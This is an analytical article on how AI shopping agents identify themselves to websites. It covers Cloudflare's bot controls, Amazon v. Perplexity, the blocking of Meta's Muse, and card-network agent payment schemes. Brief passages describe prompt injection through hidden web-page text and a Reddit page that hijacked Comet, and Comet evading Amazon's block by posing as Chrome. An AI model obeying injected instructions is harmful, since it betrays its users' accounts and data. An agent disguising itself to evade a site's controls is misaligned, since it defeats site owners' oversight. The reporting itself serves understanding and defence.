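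Cloudflare now classifies signed agents as Verified bots with the label "intermediary". An operator applies through a form. The bot must identify itself honestly, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses with a stable User-Agent line, or reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name behind an IP address. It must also obey robots.txt, keep its request rate reasonable and have no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences. Cloudflare can later remove a service if, for example, its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose or it has unpatched security holes. Rejected applicants have to ask customer support for the reason, because the dashboard doesn't show it.

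An agent that signs its requests can no longer pass as a person. Cloudflare gives signed requests from its own remote-browser product a bot score of 1, the lowest on its scale, which marks them as automated. The site's rules then determine how they are treated. Cloudflare used to leave Verified bots out of its default bot settings on every plan, but customers can now choose which AI bots to block. Since July 2026, all customers have been able to set different rules for search, agent and training bots (Cloudflare, *Your site, your rules*, 2026). Being a Verified bot therefore gets an agent recognised but doesn't guarantee it access, and recognition can count against it, as it has at Amazon and eBay.

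The programme identifies platforms and services, and a service that runs on a shared platform can get its own identity. At launch, Cloudflare's remote-browser product did not qualify as a verified bot because many different customers direct it. URL Scanner, which runs on that product, did qualify because one owner directs it and it has a separate signature. A platform could similarly give each of its business customers a separate key. Sites could then distinguish between a travel company's agents and a ticket tout's, but not between two sessions run by the same company.

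### The November 2026 post and the controls released with it

Cloudflare published Bryan Becker's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* on 5 November 2026. The article starts from the problem that a site can observe the agent but no longer the user. It concentrates on remotely hosted agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which put a company's computers between the user and the site.

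Becker lists 14 problems that such agents create for site operators, and according to Rijo, websites bear the cost of nearly all of them. A shop pays when a customer disputes an order or someone misuses a password, and a publisher loses income when an agent reads an article and nobody sees the advertisements. But an agent that completes a purchase also brings the shop a sale, perhaps one it would otherwise have missed, and a list of problems is not enough to determine whether the losses exceed such gains.

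Becker's answer relies on Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle, under which users and sites should keep the same business relationship, and every party the same security responsibilities, whether or not the user acts through an agent. A shop should be able to recognise a loyal customer who arrives through an agent and hold a dishonest customer to account. The agent and its operator must also be accountable, because an agent can do things that no user could.

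The post also sets out a four-level scale of user identity, and a new coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, is to take the work to standards bodies. The scale concerns the person behind the agent, so it is most relevant to user pseudonyms. Instance identifiers address a separate problem, which is telling apart two agents that one person is running at the same time.

A day earlier, Cloudflare had introduced new controls for personal agents in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). Site owners can now see which personal agents visit and how many requests each one sends, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), a summary of the announcement. They can allow each supported agent, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertisements. These controls apply to a whole product, so a rule about Muse affects everyone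 who uses it.

A third control uses the Hashed User ID to identify individual accounts. When someone logs in to a site, Cloudflare converts their username into a code that is very hard to reverse and stays the same at every login. Lee says Cloudflare does not store the username itself. A site owner who turns the feature on can see which accounts are busiest, notice one that logs in from several countries in a day, and block it.

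The November release also lets fraud analysts see which agents have acted for an account. Suppose a customer has only used Dots, and then Muse logs in to her account and changes the delivery address. The shop can block that account's code until it speaks to her, while Muse keeps working for everyone else.

A site can start using Hashed User IDs without any deployer's cooperation, because the deployer plays no part in creating them and the agent doesn't present them. But each ID marks an account at one site, so two agents working on the same account share an ID, and a guest who buys without logging in doesn't have one. The deployer also can't match the ID to a session in its logs. Where everyone logs in, Hashed User IDs give a site less reason to ask deployers for user pseudonyms. Instance identifiers would be most useful where agents act without an account, or where the site wants the deployer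 to investigate.

### Cloudflare's commercial interest

Cloudflare sells these controls. Customers on its free plan get a simple switch that challenges suspected bots, while rules based on a bot score or aimed at particular pages require a more expensive product, Bot Management for Enterprise. The package that includes the Hashed User ID, described in Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, is open only to customers of that Enterprise product, at no extra cost until its general release. Cloudflare also offers site owners tools to charge for access.

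Cloudflare also has products for developers of AI agents. In August 2026 it announced a wallet and a "stable identity" for agents that developers run on its platform, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity*. Cloudflare therefore stands to gain both when sites distrust unidentified agents and when developers look for a way to identify their agents.

Cloudflare benefits when site owners worry about agents, which is a reason to be careful with its traffic figures and its list of 14 problems. But independent research supports part of its account: Chen and colleagues found that about a fifth of popular sites refused requests under an AI fetcher's name. Web Bot Auth is an open draft, so a site can check a signature without buying anything from Cloudflare, although Cloudflare decides which signers it lists as well behaved.

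### Whether identity tells a site enough

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, objects that the web's new identity layer will show a site who is visiting but not whether to grant them access.

The objection is correct for a single request. A fraudster using a well-known agent service sends requests with a genuine identifier, and so does an honest customer's agent after a malicious page has hijacked it.

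Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) describes a system the company is introducing to keep checking whether Verified bots obey robots.txt and HTTP 429, the response a site sends when a visitor makes too many requests. Such a system needs lasting identifiers, because without them nobody could connect a bot's conduct today with its conduct last month.

A site can better judge whether a user is abusive if it can link that user's requests. Suppose 2% of the people who visit through agents are abusive. An abusive user does something detectably wrong in one request out of five, and an honest user sets off a false alarm in one out of 100. After one clean request, the chance that a user is abusive falls only from 2% to about 1.6%. After 20 clean requests under the same identifier, it falls to about 0.03%. If users can arrive under a new identifier each time, the site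 never learns more about them than it can from a single request.

This assumes that abusers misbehave at a steady rate. A patient fraudster can make 20 small, honest purchases and then a large fraudulent one, a temptation that Gatta and colleagues modelled. A customer's good record is also weak evidence about a session that someone has just hijacked. An identifier that lasts for one short session may cover fewer than 20 requests, so a useful record usually has to belong to the user or the deployer, with the instance identifier linked to it.

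A site can check what the user has permitted, even though it can't observe intent. Loosemore would have a service verify the signature, then check that the person's permission covers this exact action and has not expired or been cancelled. The service would then apply its own limits, such as capping spending or asking the person to confirm anything unusual or irreversible before it happens. If a hijacked agent had permission to spend $300 on a flight, these checks would stop it from buying $5,000 in gift cards, even though its signature was valid. Loosemore recommends limiting the action itself partly because such limits still work when an agent has no identifier.

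## The risk that identified agents are shut out by competitors

A retailer that can recognise agents can stop a single session that misbehaves, but it can also block, slow or charge every agent that a competitor runs. This risk is the strongest commercial reason for a deployer to leave its agents unidentified. Retailers are most likely to use recognition this way if they run a rival agent or earn a lot from advertisements that agents skip. The disputes so far have been about identifying the deployer or its product, and no retailer involved appears to have asked for an instance identifier.

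### What a shop loses when an agent does the shopping

TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue for the previous year at $68 billion, around 10% of the company's total revenue. Much of this advertising appears in Amazon's search results, where sellers pay to have "sponsored" products near the top. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork, points out that an agent can ignore those products and rank the rest by what the user wants. Amazon has shopping assistants too, but they keep the customer in its store. "Help Me Decide" still requires a person to look at the website, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted. An outside agent can compare Amazon's price with another shop's, but Amazon's assistant Rufus covers only products sold on Amazon, according to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*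 (2026), which the digital-rights group filed in support of Amazon's opponent.

Such a shop gains by refusing honest agents if enough of their users come back and shop in person. Suppose it earns $2 on each order, as in the earlier examples, plus $0.50 in advertising when a person does the browsing. Each user who comes back is then worth $2.50, against $2 for an order placed by an agent, so refusal pays if more than 80% come back. If the shop also pays the deployer a $0.40 commission on each agent order, the threshold falls to 64%. A shop with no advertising and no commissions never gains by refusing honest agents, but a famous shop with loyal customers and a large advertising business often might.

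Alternatively, an access fee of $0.50 per order would replace the lost advertising revenue, but it would also take everything the deployer earned from a served task in the earlier model.

A site could also treat agents differently without refusing them. Educated Guesswork describes a hotel that hides an instruction in its web page telling AI systems the user now wants a big suite. If the instruction is in plain text, ordinary guests may notice it and complain. A hotel that knew which visitors were agents could show the instruction only to them.

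### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity is an AI company that makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Its dispute with Amazon began with an earlier product, "Buy with Pro". Kaba (2025), in a letter for Amazon titled *Demand to Cease and Desist*, says that in November 2024 this feature was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because those customers might have trouble returning goods. By Kaba's account, Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms.

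In early August 2025, Amazon found Comet's assistant working inside customers' accounts. Comet was sending the same User-Agent string as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant, as its Conditions of Use require of all agents, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked it. Within 24 hours, Kaba wrote, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block.

The identifier in dispute was a User-Agent string, which would have shown that the visitor was Perplexity's assistant but not which session was running. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the string would have let Amazon "identify and block the Assistant". Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store, so Perplexity had good reason to expect that Amazon would use the string to block its agent.

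Kaba's letter of 31 October 2025 demanded that Perplexity both identify its agents and "respect decisions Amazon makes regarding agentic activities". Amazon sued four days later. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA is the main US law against hacking and allows both criminal penalties and private lawsuits.

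On 9 March 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that it didn't matter that Amazon's customers had let the assistant into their own accounts. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, which suspended the injunction during the appeal, as Retail Insight Network reported.

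The appeal turned on how Comet works. EFF divides it into three parts:

1. An ordinary browser on the user's computer requests pages from Amazon and stores the cookie that keeps the user logged in.
2. The assistant, also on the user's computer, reads the page that the browser displays and carries out clicks and other actions there.
3. Perplexity's servers receive the user's instructions and information about the page, work out the next step, and send it back to the assistant.

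Only the browser communicates with Amazon. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under either law. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the assistant as a tool, so on these facts the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers.

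The court limited its holding to these facts and laws, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose deployer's servers contact the shop directly. The court also left open contract and tort claims, and it said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court decided only who was likely to win on the evidence so far.

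The claims it left open could matter a great deal. Ropes & Gray points to hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA in 2022, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continues in the district court.

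### Why Amazon wanted a name and Perplexity withheld one

Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself partly for security reasons. Kaba cited press reports that a single click on a malicious link could make Comet's assistant steal data, and that Comet would follow an obvious phishing email to a fake site and ask its user for bank details. If Amazon knew which visits came from Comet, it could watch them more closely or restrict them.

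Educated Guesswork agrees that such attacks are possible. In one demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing hidden instructions, and the attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account and email from their Gmail. But the post compares the danger to Amazon's customers with that of an ordinary browser vulnerability, and doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit. According to Cooley, the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing, but it was deciding whether Amazon needed an injunction. Amazon could still have a good security reason for wanting to know when an assistant is acting, since a hijacked assistant may do things its user never asked for.

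Amazon's second reason was customer experience. Kaba wrote that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. SiliconANGLE reported that early users sometimes got the wrong thing. But they had chosen to use Comet, and the court considered this evidence of harm weak and abstract. Amazon also complained about the cost of tracing Comet's traffic and rebuilding its defences after each workaround. An honest identifier would have saved most of that money, but only by making Comet easier to block.

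Amazon publicly compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it said act openly and let restaurants and airlines choose whether to take part. But EFF's brief lists lawsuits in which Southwest and Ryanair used the CFAA against companies that compared or sold their fares. It also cites an estimate by the legal scholar Charles Duan that weaker fare comparison has cost consumers $7.3 billion a year, with some prices rising more than 20%. EFF was arguing for one side, and the estimate covers only airfares, but it suggests how much consumers could lose when sellers can exclude tools that compare prices.

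Perplexity argued that the agent belongs to the user. It calls such assistants "user agents" and says they deserve the same digital rights as the people they work for, according to Storyboard18. In its appeal, it argued that Comet acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it also accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads" and sponsored results. Perplexity stands to gain from this account, but Amazon's advertising revenue makes it plausible.

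Comet's use of another browser's name can also be defended on technical grounds. Websites have long used the User-Agent string to switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers include other browsers' names in it. Chrome's string includes "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari", but it also includes "Chrome", while Comet's string didn't identify it as Comet. Perplexity therefore went further than ordinary browser makers, although Comet would have risked worse service under its own name even if Amazon had never objected to it.

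### Amazon and eBay block Muse

The same dispute arose with a much larger company when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. On 20 September, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon said that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or that Meta ran it. According to TechSpot, Muse users who try to shop on Amazon now see a pop-up message that the AI does not have permission. TechSpot also reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

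When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could not directly see a user's password or payment details. Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers, where a separate, secure system stores the login details. TechSpot notes that Amazon's account partly contradicts Meta's, but the two companies may be describing different things. If the password is on Meta's computers, Amazon can reasonably say that Meta holds it, even if the AI model never reads it.

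Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse even though it had not identified itself, so staying anonymous doesn't always preserve access, especially for an agent that runs on its deployer's own cloud. But the lack of a name did limit how Amazon could object. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use because Muse had no User-Agent name that a robots.txt file could list. If Muse had used a stable name, Amazon could have told it to stay away with one line in that file. A stable name therefore makes it easier for any site to refuse an agent.

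eBay's restrictions appeared in November. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, describes the case of a user who had spent several weeks getting a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay from Muse, until the agent reported that the site had blocked it. When reporters at The Verge tried other searches, Muse sometimes sent them to outside sites that copied eBay's listings. Its access was still inconsistent on 12 November.

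eBay had already changed its user agreement to ban agents that place orders without human review, but Muse's digest involved only browsing. A spokesperson said that eBay had restricted agents in certain cases, including unauthorised scraping and the use of its data to train AI models, and that it wanted to preserve the experience that buyers and sellers expect. The spokesperson later added that there was no blanket ban and that eBay permits AI search and some navigation by agents. eBay did not explain why Muse lost access, and Meta declined to comment. It is therefore unclear whether eBay was protecting its listings, its own AI features or its bargaining position, since it is also in talks with potential partners about outside agents.

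Some shops have a reason to restrict agents that has little to do with competition. In October, The Verge found that Muse could keep a second-hand designer item on hold at The RealReal by repeatedly adding it to a user's cart. The RealReal then updated its bot controls. If many agents held items this way, other customers couldn't buy them. The shop could prevent this without banning Muse by limiting how often any account may put the same item in its cart.

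### Retailers that admit agents on terms

Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). The retailer is discussing with Meta how Muse should do this. The requirement covers the deployer or product and the user, so Home Depot would know that Muse was acting for a particular customer but might not be able to tell two of that customer's sessions apart.

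Walmart planned to launch Agent Profiles in November. Customers can cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, or approve every order themselves, and the agent never sees their card details. Hijacked agents are one of the dangers Amazon cites, and these controls limit what such an agent could spend or steal.

Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has gone furthest in allowing agents. According to Apetrei, it opened its catalogue of one billion listings so that agents can buy for shoppers. Target lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others.

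Advertising revenue may be one reason for these differences. Shopify's business depends on other merchants' sales, so a purchase through an agent is probably worth about as much to it as one by a person. Amazon has more advertising revenue to lose. But advertising can't be the whole explanation, since Walmart sells it too. A retailer trying to win customers from Amazon has a further reason to welcome agents that Amazon refuses.

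Retailers may also pay for the sales that agents bring them instead of charging agents for access. In a PYMNTS survey, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on agent sales. A large deployer that brings in many buyers can bargain over such terms, including how its agents identify themselves, while a new deployer with few users has much less to offer.

### Why a promise of fair treatment is hard to believe

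The deployer in the earlier model gained from identification because it raised access from 70% to 90%. This assumed that the site would keep treating identified agents well. If there is instead a probability q that the site will refuse all identified agents, an identified agent's access is (1 − q) × 0.90. With a served task worth $0.50 and identification costing $0.05, identifying the agent is more profitable than staying anonymous only if q is below about 11%.

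Sites that want deployers to identify their agents face what economists call a commitment problem. A site may sincerely promise to treat identified agents fairly. But once deployers identify their agents, the site still has advertising income or a rival agent to protect, and the identifiers make it easy to refuse those agents. Deployers can foresee this, so they don't identify their agents, even when both sides would be better off if they did and the site kept its promise.

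Amazon asked Perplexity to identify Comet and let Amazon decide afterwards what to do with that information, but it made no promise of access. It also separately asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet. Kaba's letter invited AI companies to discuss how they could improve customers' experience, and Storyboard18 reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to "partner with third-party agents". Neither statement gave Perplexity a reason to think that Amazon would allow Comet on its site if Comet identified itself.

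Deployers also have trouble making credible promises. If Kaba's account is right, Perplexity agreed in 2024 to keep its agents off Amazon, then sent them back without telling the company. A shop that admits an identified agent on condition that it obeys certain rules has to consider that the deployer may disguise the agent again when a rule becomes inconvenient.

Shops also have a reason to treat identified agents well, because deployers can respond to mistreatment by making their agents anonymous again, and the shop then loses the information it wanted. This threat is credible for Comet, which runs on the user's own computer and looks much like Chrome. It is weaker for Muse, which Amazon could recognise without Meta's help.

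Written terms agreed in advance can also help, such as a contract that bars a shop from treating identified agents worse than human customers. Home Depot's talks with Meta may produce such a contract, because Meta can settle the terms before Muse starts identifying itself. But a small deployer can't negotiate separately with thousands of shops.

Instance identifiers would weaken the security argument for refusing a whole product, since a shop could block just the hijacked session. Where customers log in, the identifiers would probably add little to the risk that a shop blocks agents for commercial reasons. Amazon already knows from the login cookie whose account is in use. It doesn't know that software is doing the shopping or which company is behind it, but a deployer identifier would supply both facts.

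A deployer might therefore accept an instance identifier that lets a shop report a bad session without revealing which company issued it. That would make it harder for the shop to single out a competitor. If the identifier showed that the visitor was an agent, the shop could still refuse every outside agent, as Amazon does.

### What the ruling changes in the bargain

Before August, a deployer that stayed anonymous against a shop's wishes risked losing a lawsuit under the CFAA. The earlier model left out this risk. If it costs the deployer an expected amount for each unidentified task, identification becomes attractive even when the shop's promise is doubtful:

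| Expected legal cost per unidentified task | Highest chance of refusal at which identification still pays |
| --- | --- |
| $0.00 | 11% |
| $0.05 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 33% |
| $0.20 | 56% |

The figures are illustrative, but they show the direction of the effect. The Ninth Circuit made a successful CFAA claim less likely, which reduced the legal risk of anonymity for agents built like Comet. A shop that wants those agents to identify themselves now has to offer better treatment or promise it more credibly. The ruling also makes anonymity safer for careless or dishonest deployers who use the same design and don't intend to identify their agents on any terms.

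The change is smaller for agents that run in the cloud. Muse runs on Meta's computers, which presumably contact the shop's servers directly, and the court expressly left that situation open. Cooley advises that agents carry greater legal risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. Deployers could respond by moving more of their agents' work to the user's device, where sites have more trouble telling an agent from a person. The ruling could then make voluntary identification less common and detection harder.

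Contract law may restore some of the pressure to identify agents. Amazon can still enforce its Conditions of Use, and the court's footnote refers to terms "for its users". Amazon could close the accounts of customers who shop through unidentified agents. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether it could also sue them. Some of the consequences of anonymity would then shift from the deployer to its customers, who may not know how their browser identifies itself. Deployers would have to weigh the risk of losing users if their agents are unidentified against that of losing access if they are identified.

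### The owner's right to refuse and the case for competition

Website owners reply that they are entitled to choose whom they serve and on what terms. Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing that the August ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for powerful and potentially destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). Goldman takes this argument seriously, noting that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that operators need a legal right to exclude hostile visitors. But he expects operators to claim more than they need, and warns that ordinary people could face legal trouble if they had to check for permission before visiting each site.

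EFF responds that a general right to exclude software would reach far beyond shopping agents, and could let sites forbid password managers or the screen readers that people with visual impairments use. EFF also says that companies have used the CFAA for decades against tools that help customers compare prices. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity likewise accused Amazon in its appeal of stifling competition to promote its own AI tools.

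These arguments partly persuaded the Ninth Circuit. In a passage that MediaPost quotes, the court reasoned that barring Comet would leave shoppers with fewer options and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." But it was deciding whether an injunction served the public interest, not whether Amazon had broken competition law. The decision denies Amazon one legal means of excluding Comet for now, but it does not require Amazon to admit Comet, and Amazon can still look for a better technical block.

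An antitrust claim would have to establish that refusing a rival's agent is itself unlawful. New Jersey's attorney general has filed an antitrust suit against Amazon, but Retail Insight Network describes it as separate from the Perplexity case. If competition authorities limited refusals, they would also have to decide which reasons a shop may give. If they let shops exclude agents for security, they would need a way to test shops' security claims, since Amazon has cited security each time it has blocked a competitor's agent.

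Journalists and researchers, rather than shoppers, may have the strongest case against compulsory identification. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that they need automated tools to investigate large platforms, and quotes an earlier Ninth Circuit warning that full control over data could create "information monopolies". EFF gives the example of a program that ProPublica wrote in 2016 to imitate an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription. ProPublica found that the ranking of products by price was hiding the best deals from many shoppers. If the program had been required to identify itself, Amazon could have blocked it or shown it a different ranking.

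## Payment networks, insurers and the allocation of losses

A merchant that lets AI agents buy from it may have to pay for their mistakes. When a card purchase goes wrong, the loss often falls on whoever can't prove what happened. Under the card networks' rules, that is usually the merchant, so merchants have a reason to want better records. The agent's deployer holds the most useful records, but those rules don't make it liable for a disputed purchase.

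### One disputed order

Currency Research's *Pioneering Agentic Payments Technology to Power Commerce in the Age of AI* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy the best size 12 running shoes and gets 12 pairs. Suppose each pair costs $120. The cardholder finds a $1,440 charge on her statement and complains to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card.

If a cardholder says she never authorised a payment, the issuer generally refunds her, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). It can then use a chargeback to recover the money from the merchant's bank, and ultimately from the merchant, unless the merchant has enough evidence that the payment was authorised.

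She could also accept that her agent placed the order but complain about the quantity, which the networks treat as a consumer dispute instead of fraud. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that fights chargebacks for merchants, points out that the same purchase can be classified either way, depending on what the cardholder says. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute code for an agent's error, according to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*.

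In the United States, her chances also depend on which card she used, and are probably better with a credit card. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that Regulation E, which covers debit cards, presumes that a transfer was authorised if the consumer gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent then did something she didn't intend. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, arguably treats the agent's payment as authorised too, but it lets her dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears that loss.

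Goodwin considers the division of losses between customers and banks largely settled. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* treats it as less settled, because Regulation E was written for payments that a consumer either authorised or didn't, and a payment made by an agent with real but limited authority fits neither case well. Regulators have not yet said how the regulation's definitions apply to AI agents. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that in the UK, a customer who approves a payment with a PIN or fingerprint is ordinarily bound by it even if an AI system chose the goods, but the payment provider has to prove that it authenticated the payment properly.

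The shoe shop must now explain an order it knows little about. Merchants usually dispute chargebacks using the customer's internet address, device details and browsing history. When an agent places the order, those details often describe the deployer's servers or don't exist. The shop may not know an agent was involved, since some agents type the customer's card details into the ordinary checkout form.

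As in the earlier dispute over hiking boots, the shop can't tell whether the customer changed her mind, the agent misread her or a thief used her card. Identifiers would help each party rule some of these out:

| Party | No identifier | Signed deployer identifier | Instance identifier linked to a log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardholder | Has her own account and any chat history she kept | Can show whose agent placed the order | Can point to the session in which she asked for size 12 |
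| Issuer | Sees that someone used her card | Sees that a known company's agent used it | Can ask the deployer about one session |
| Merchant | Can show that someone ordered 12 pairs | Can show that an agent ordered them | Can answer a false claim, if the deployer shares the log |
| Deployer | May not know that the order was its agent's | Must search its sessions by time and amount | Can retrieve the log and see whether the agent misread her |

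The deployer holds the log in the last column and has little commercial reason to share it if it shows that the agent made the mistake. Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, its payment service, the company may share records of a purchase but does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it, according to Chargeflow.

The log could be worth much more to the shop than it costs to make findable. Suppose a shop takes 1,000 agent orders of $120 each and customers dispute 3% of them, putting $3,600 at risk. If session records let the shop win a third of those disputes, it saves $1,200, or $1.20 per order. In the earlier model, identification cost the deployer five cents per task. The shop could profitably pay the deployer that amount for every order, but unless it does, the deployer bears the cost and gets none of the savings.

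The saving also depends on banks accepting the records as evidence. TinyFish notes that the networks' public dispute guides have no field for what the customer told the agent to do. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh calls a dispute without a signed record of the shopper's authorisation "a coin flip" and adds that issuers tend to side with the cardholder. Suresh runs agentic commerce at Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants and argues on their behalf.

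Merchants have a second reason to keep track of agent orders. Visa monitors merchants that receive at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month, if these amount to at least 1.5% of their online Visa sales. In an example from Chargeflow with invented figures, a shop with a dispute rate of 0.6% on ordinary orders and 6% on agent orders has an overall rate of 1.68% once agents place a fifth of its orders. A shop that recorded the deployer behind each agent order could find out whether one agent service was causing most of the disputes and, if so, stop accepting its orders.

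### What Visa, Mastercard and Ant ask of agents

Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin reports that a company whose agents pay for users must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits the user set and keep records of each transaction. Chargeflow says the October edition of the rules also requires the agent to pay with a token, a substitute for the real card number, and requires order confirmations to stay available for at least 120 days.

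Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check that an agent is registered. Like Mastercard's Agent Pay, it builds on Web Bot Auth, the signing method described earlier. *Securing agentic commerce*, written by Lohe and Allen for Cloudflare, explains that in both schemes the card network publishes the public keys of its registered agents. The agent tags each signed request as browsing or paying. It also includes a nonce, a value used only once, so that an attacker who copies the request can't reuse it.

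A nonce is unique, but it doesn't identify an instance because it changes with every request. The shop therefore can't use it to connect a session's browsing to its payment. The key stays the same, but it belongs to the registered agent and covers everyone who uses that agent. The protocols can also link an agent to a consumer, which helps a shop recognise a returning customer but doesn't distinguish between two sessions the customer is running at once.

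Mastercard issues "agentic tokens", card credentials tied to a registered agent. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained* says that each token is limited to one session and one merchant. If this second-hand account is right, the token is closer to an instance identifier than anything else in these schemes. But it would identify the session only where the agent pays, and since each merchant would get a different token, the tokens alone would not link a session's purchases at different merchants.

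Mastercard has put more of its effort into recording what the customer wanted. It has released an open-source specification for this, described in Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, explains that the system links the user to a cryptographic key and records the limits placed on the agent. Each party sees only the part it needs. The record can also prove that a payment belongs to the checkout the user approved, according to a copy of the specification's summary in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*.

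In the shoe dispute, such a record would be most useful if the customer had approved the final checkout. It would show 12 pairs for $1,440, and she would have trouble denying that she had agreed. If she had only authorized the agent to buy any running shoes for up to $1,500, the order would be within her limits even though it wasn't what she wanted. The signed record would then support the shop, but only the session's log could show why the agent bought 12 pairs.

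ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, avoids much of this problem by requiring the user to approve each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID, and to approve it again if the items or the amount change. Requiring approval every time reduces the need for session records in disputes, but it makes the agent less convenient.

Ant International, which runs the Alipay+ network of digital wallets, has an Agentic Mobile Protocol. It gives each AI agent a digital identity, certifies what the agent may do and adds an Agent Trust Rating, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol*. "Each AI agent" could mean a product, one customer's copy of it or a single session.

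On 10 September 2026, Ant International (2026) announced that it was working with Mastercard and Visa on a shared "Know Your Agent" framework. The framework would link each agent to "a validated operator, cardholder, or business", test it against common security requirements and monitor its transactions. Each network would still make its own decisions. According to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*, Ant's chief innovation officer said that an agent registered with Ant would not have to register again with Visa or Mastercard. That would reduce the burden of identification on deployers. But Vaughn noted in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard* that the framework had no specifications, governance or timeline.

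| Scheme | What identifies the agent | Link to the user | Link to the merchant and amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Registered agent's key | Information that helps the shop recognise the buyer | Signature covers the shop's web address; payment details can be sent with it |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Registered agent's key and token | Cardholder's account behind the token | Token limited to one merchant, according to Eco |
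| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | User's delegation to the agent | User's cryptographic key | User's limits, or the exact checkout the user approved |
| Know Your Agent framework | Validated operator, cardholder or business | Possible, if the cardholder is the validated party | Not addressed |

EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework for agent payments in 2026. It proposes a shared record of the customer's intent, which banks and merchants could consult throughout, for example, a monthly budget. EMVCo says only that it "may consider" a way to identify the agent later. The card industry has therefore prioritized proving what the customer permitted, and none of these schemes clearly requires a lasting identifier for an instance.

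### Whether any rule yet shifts the loss

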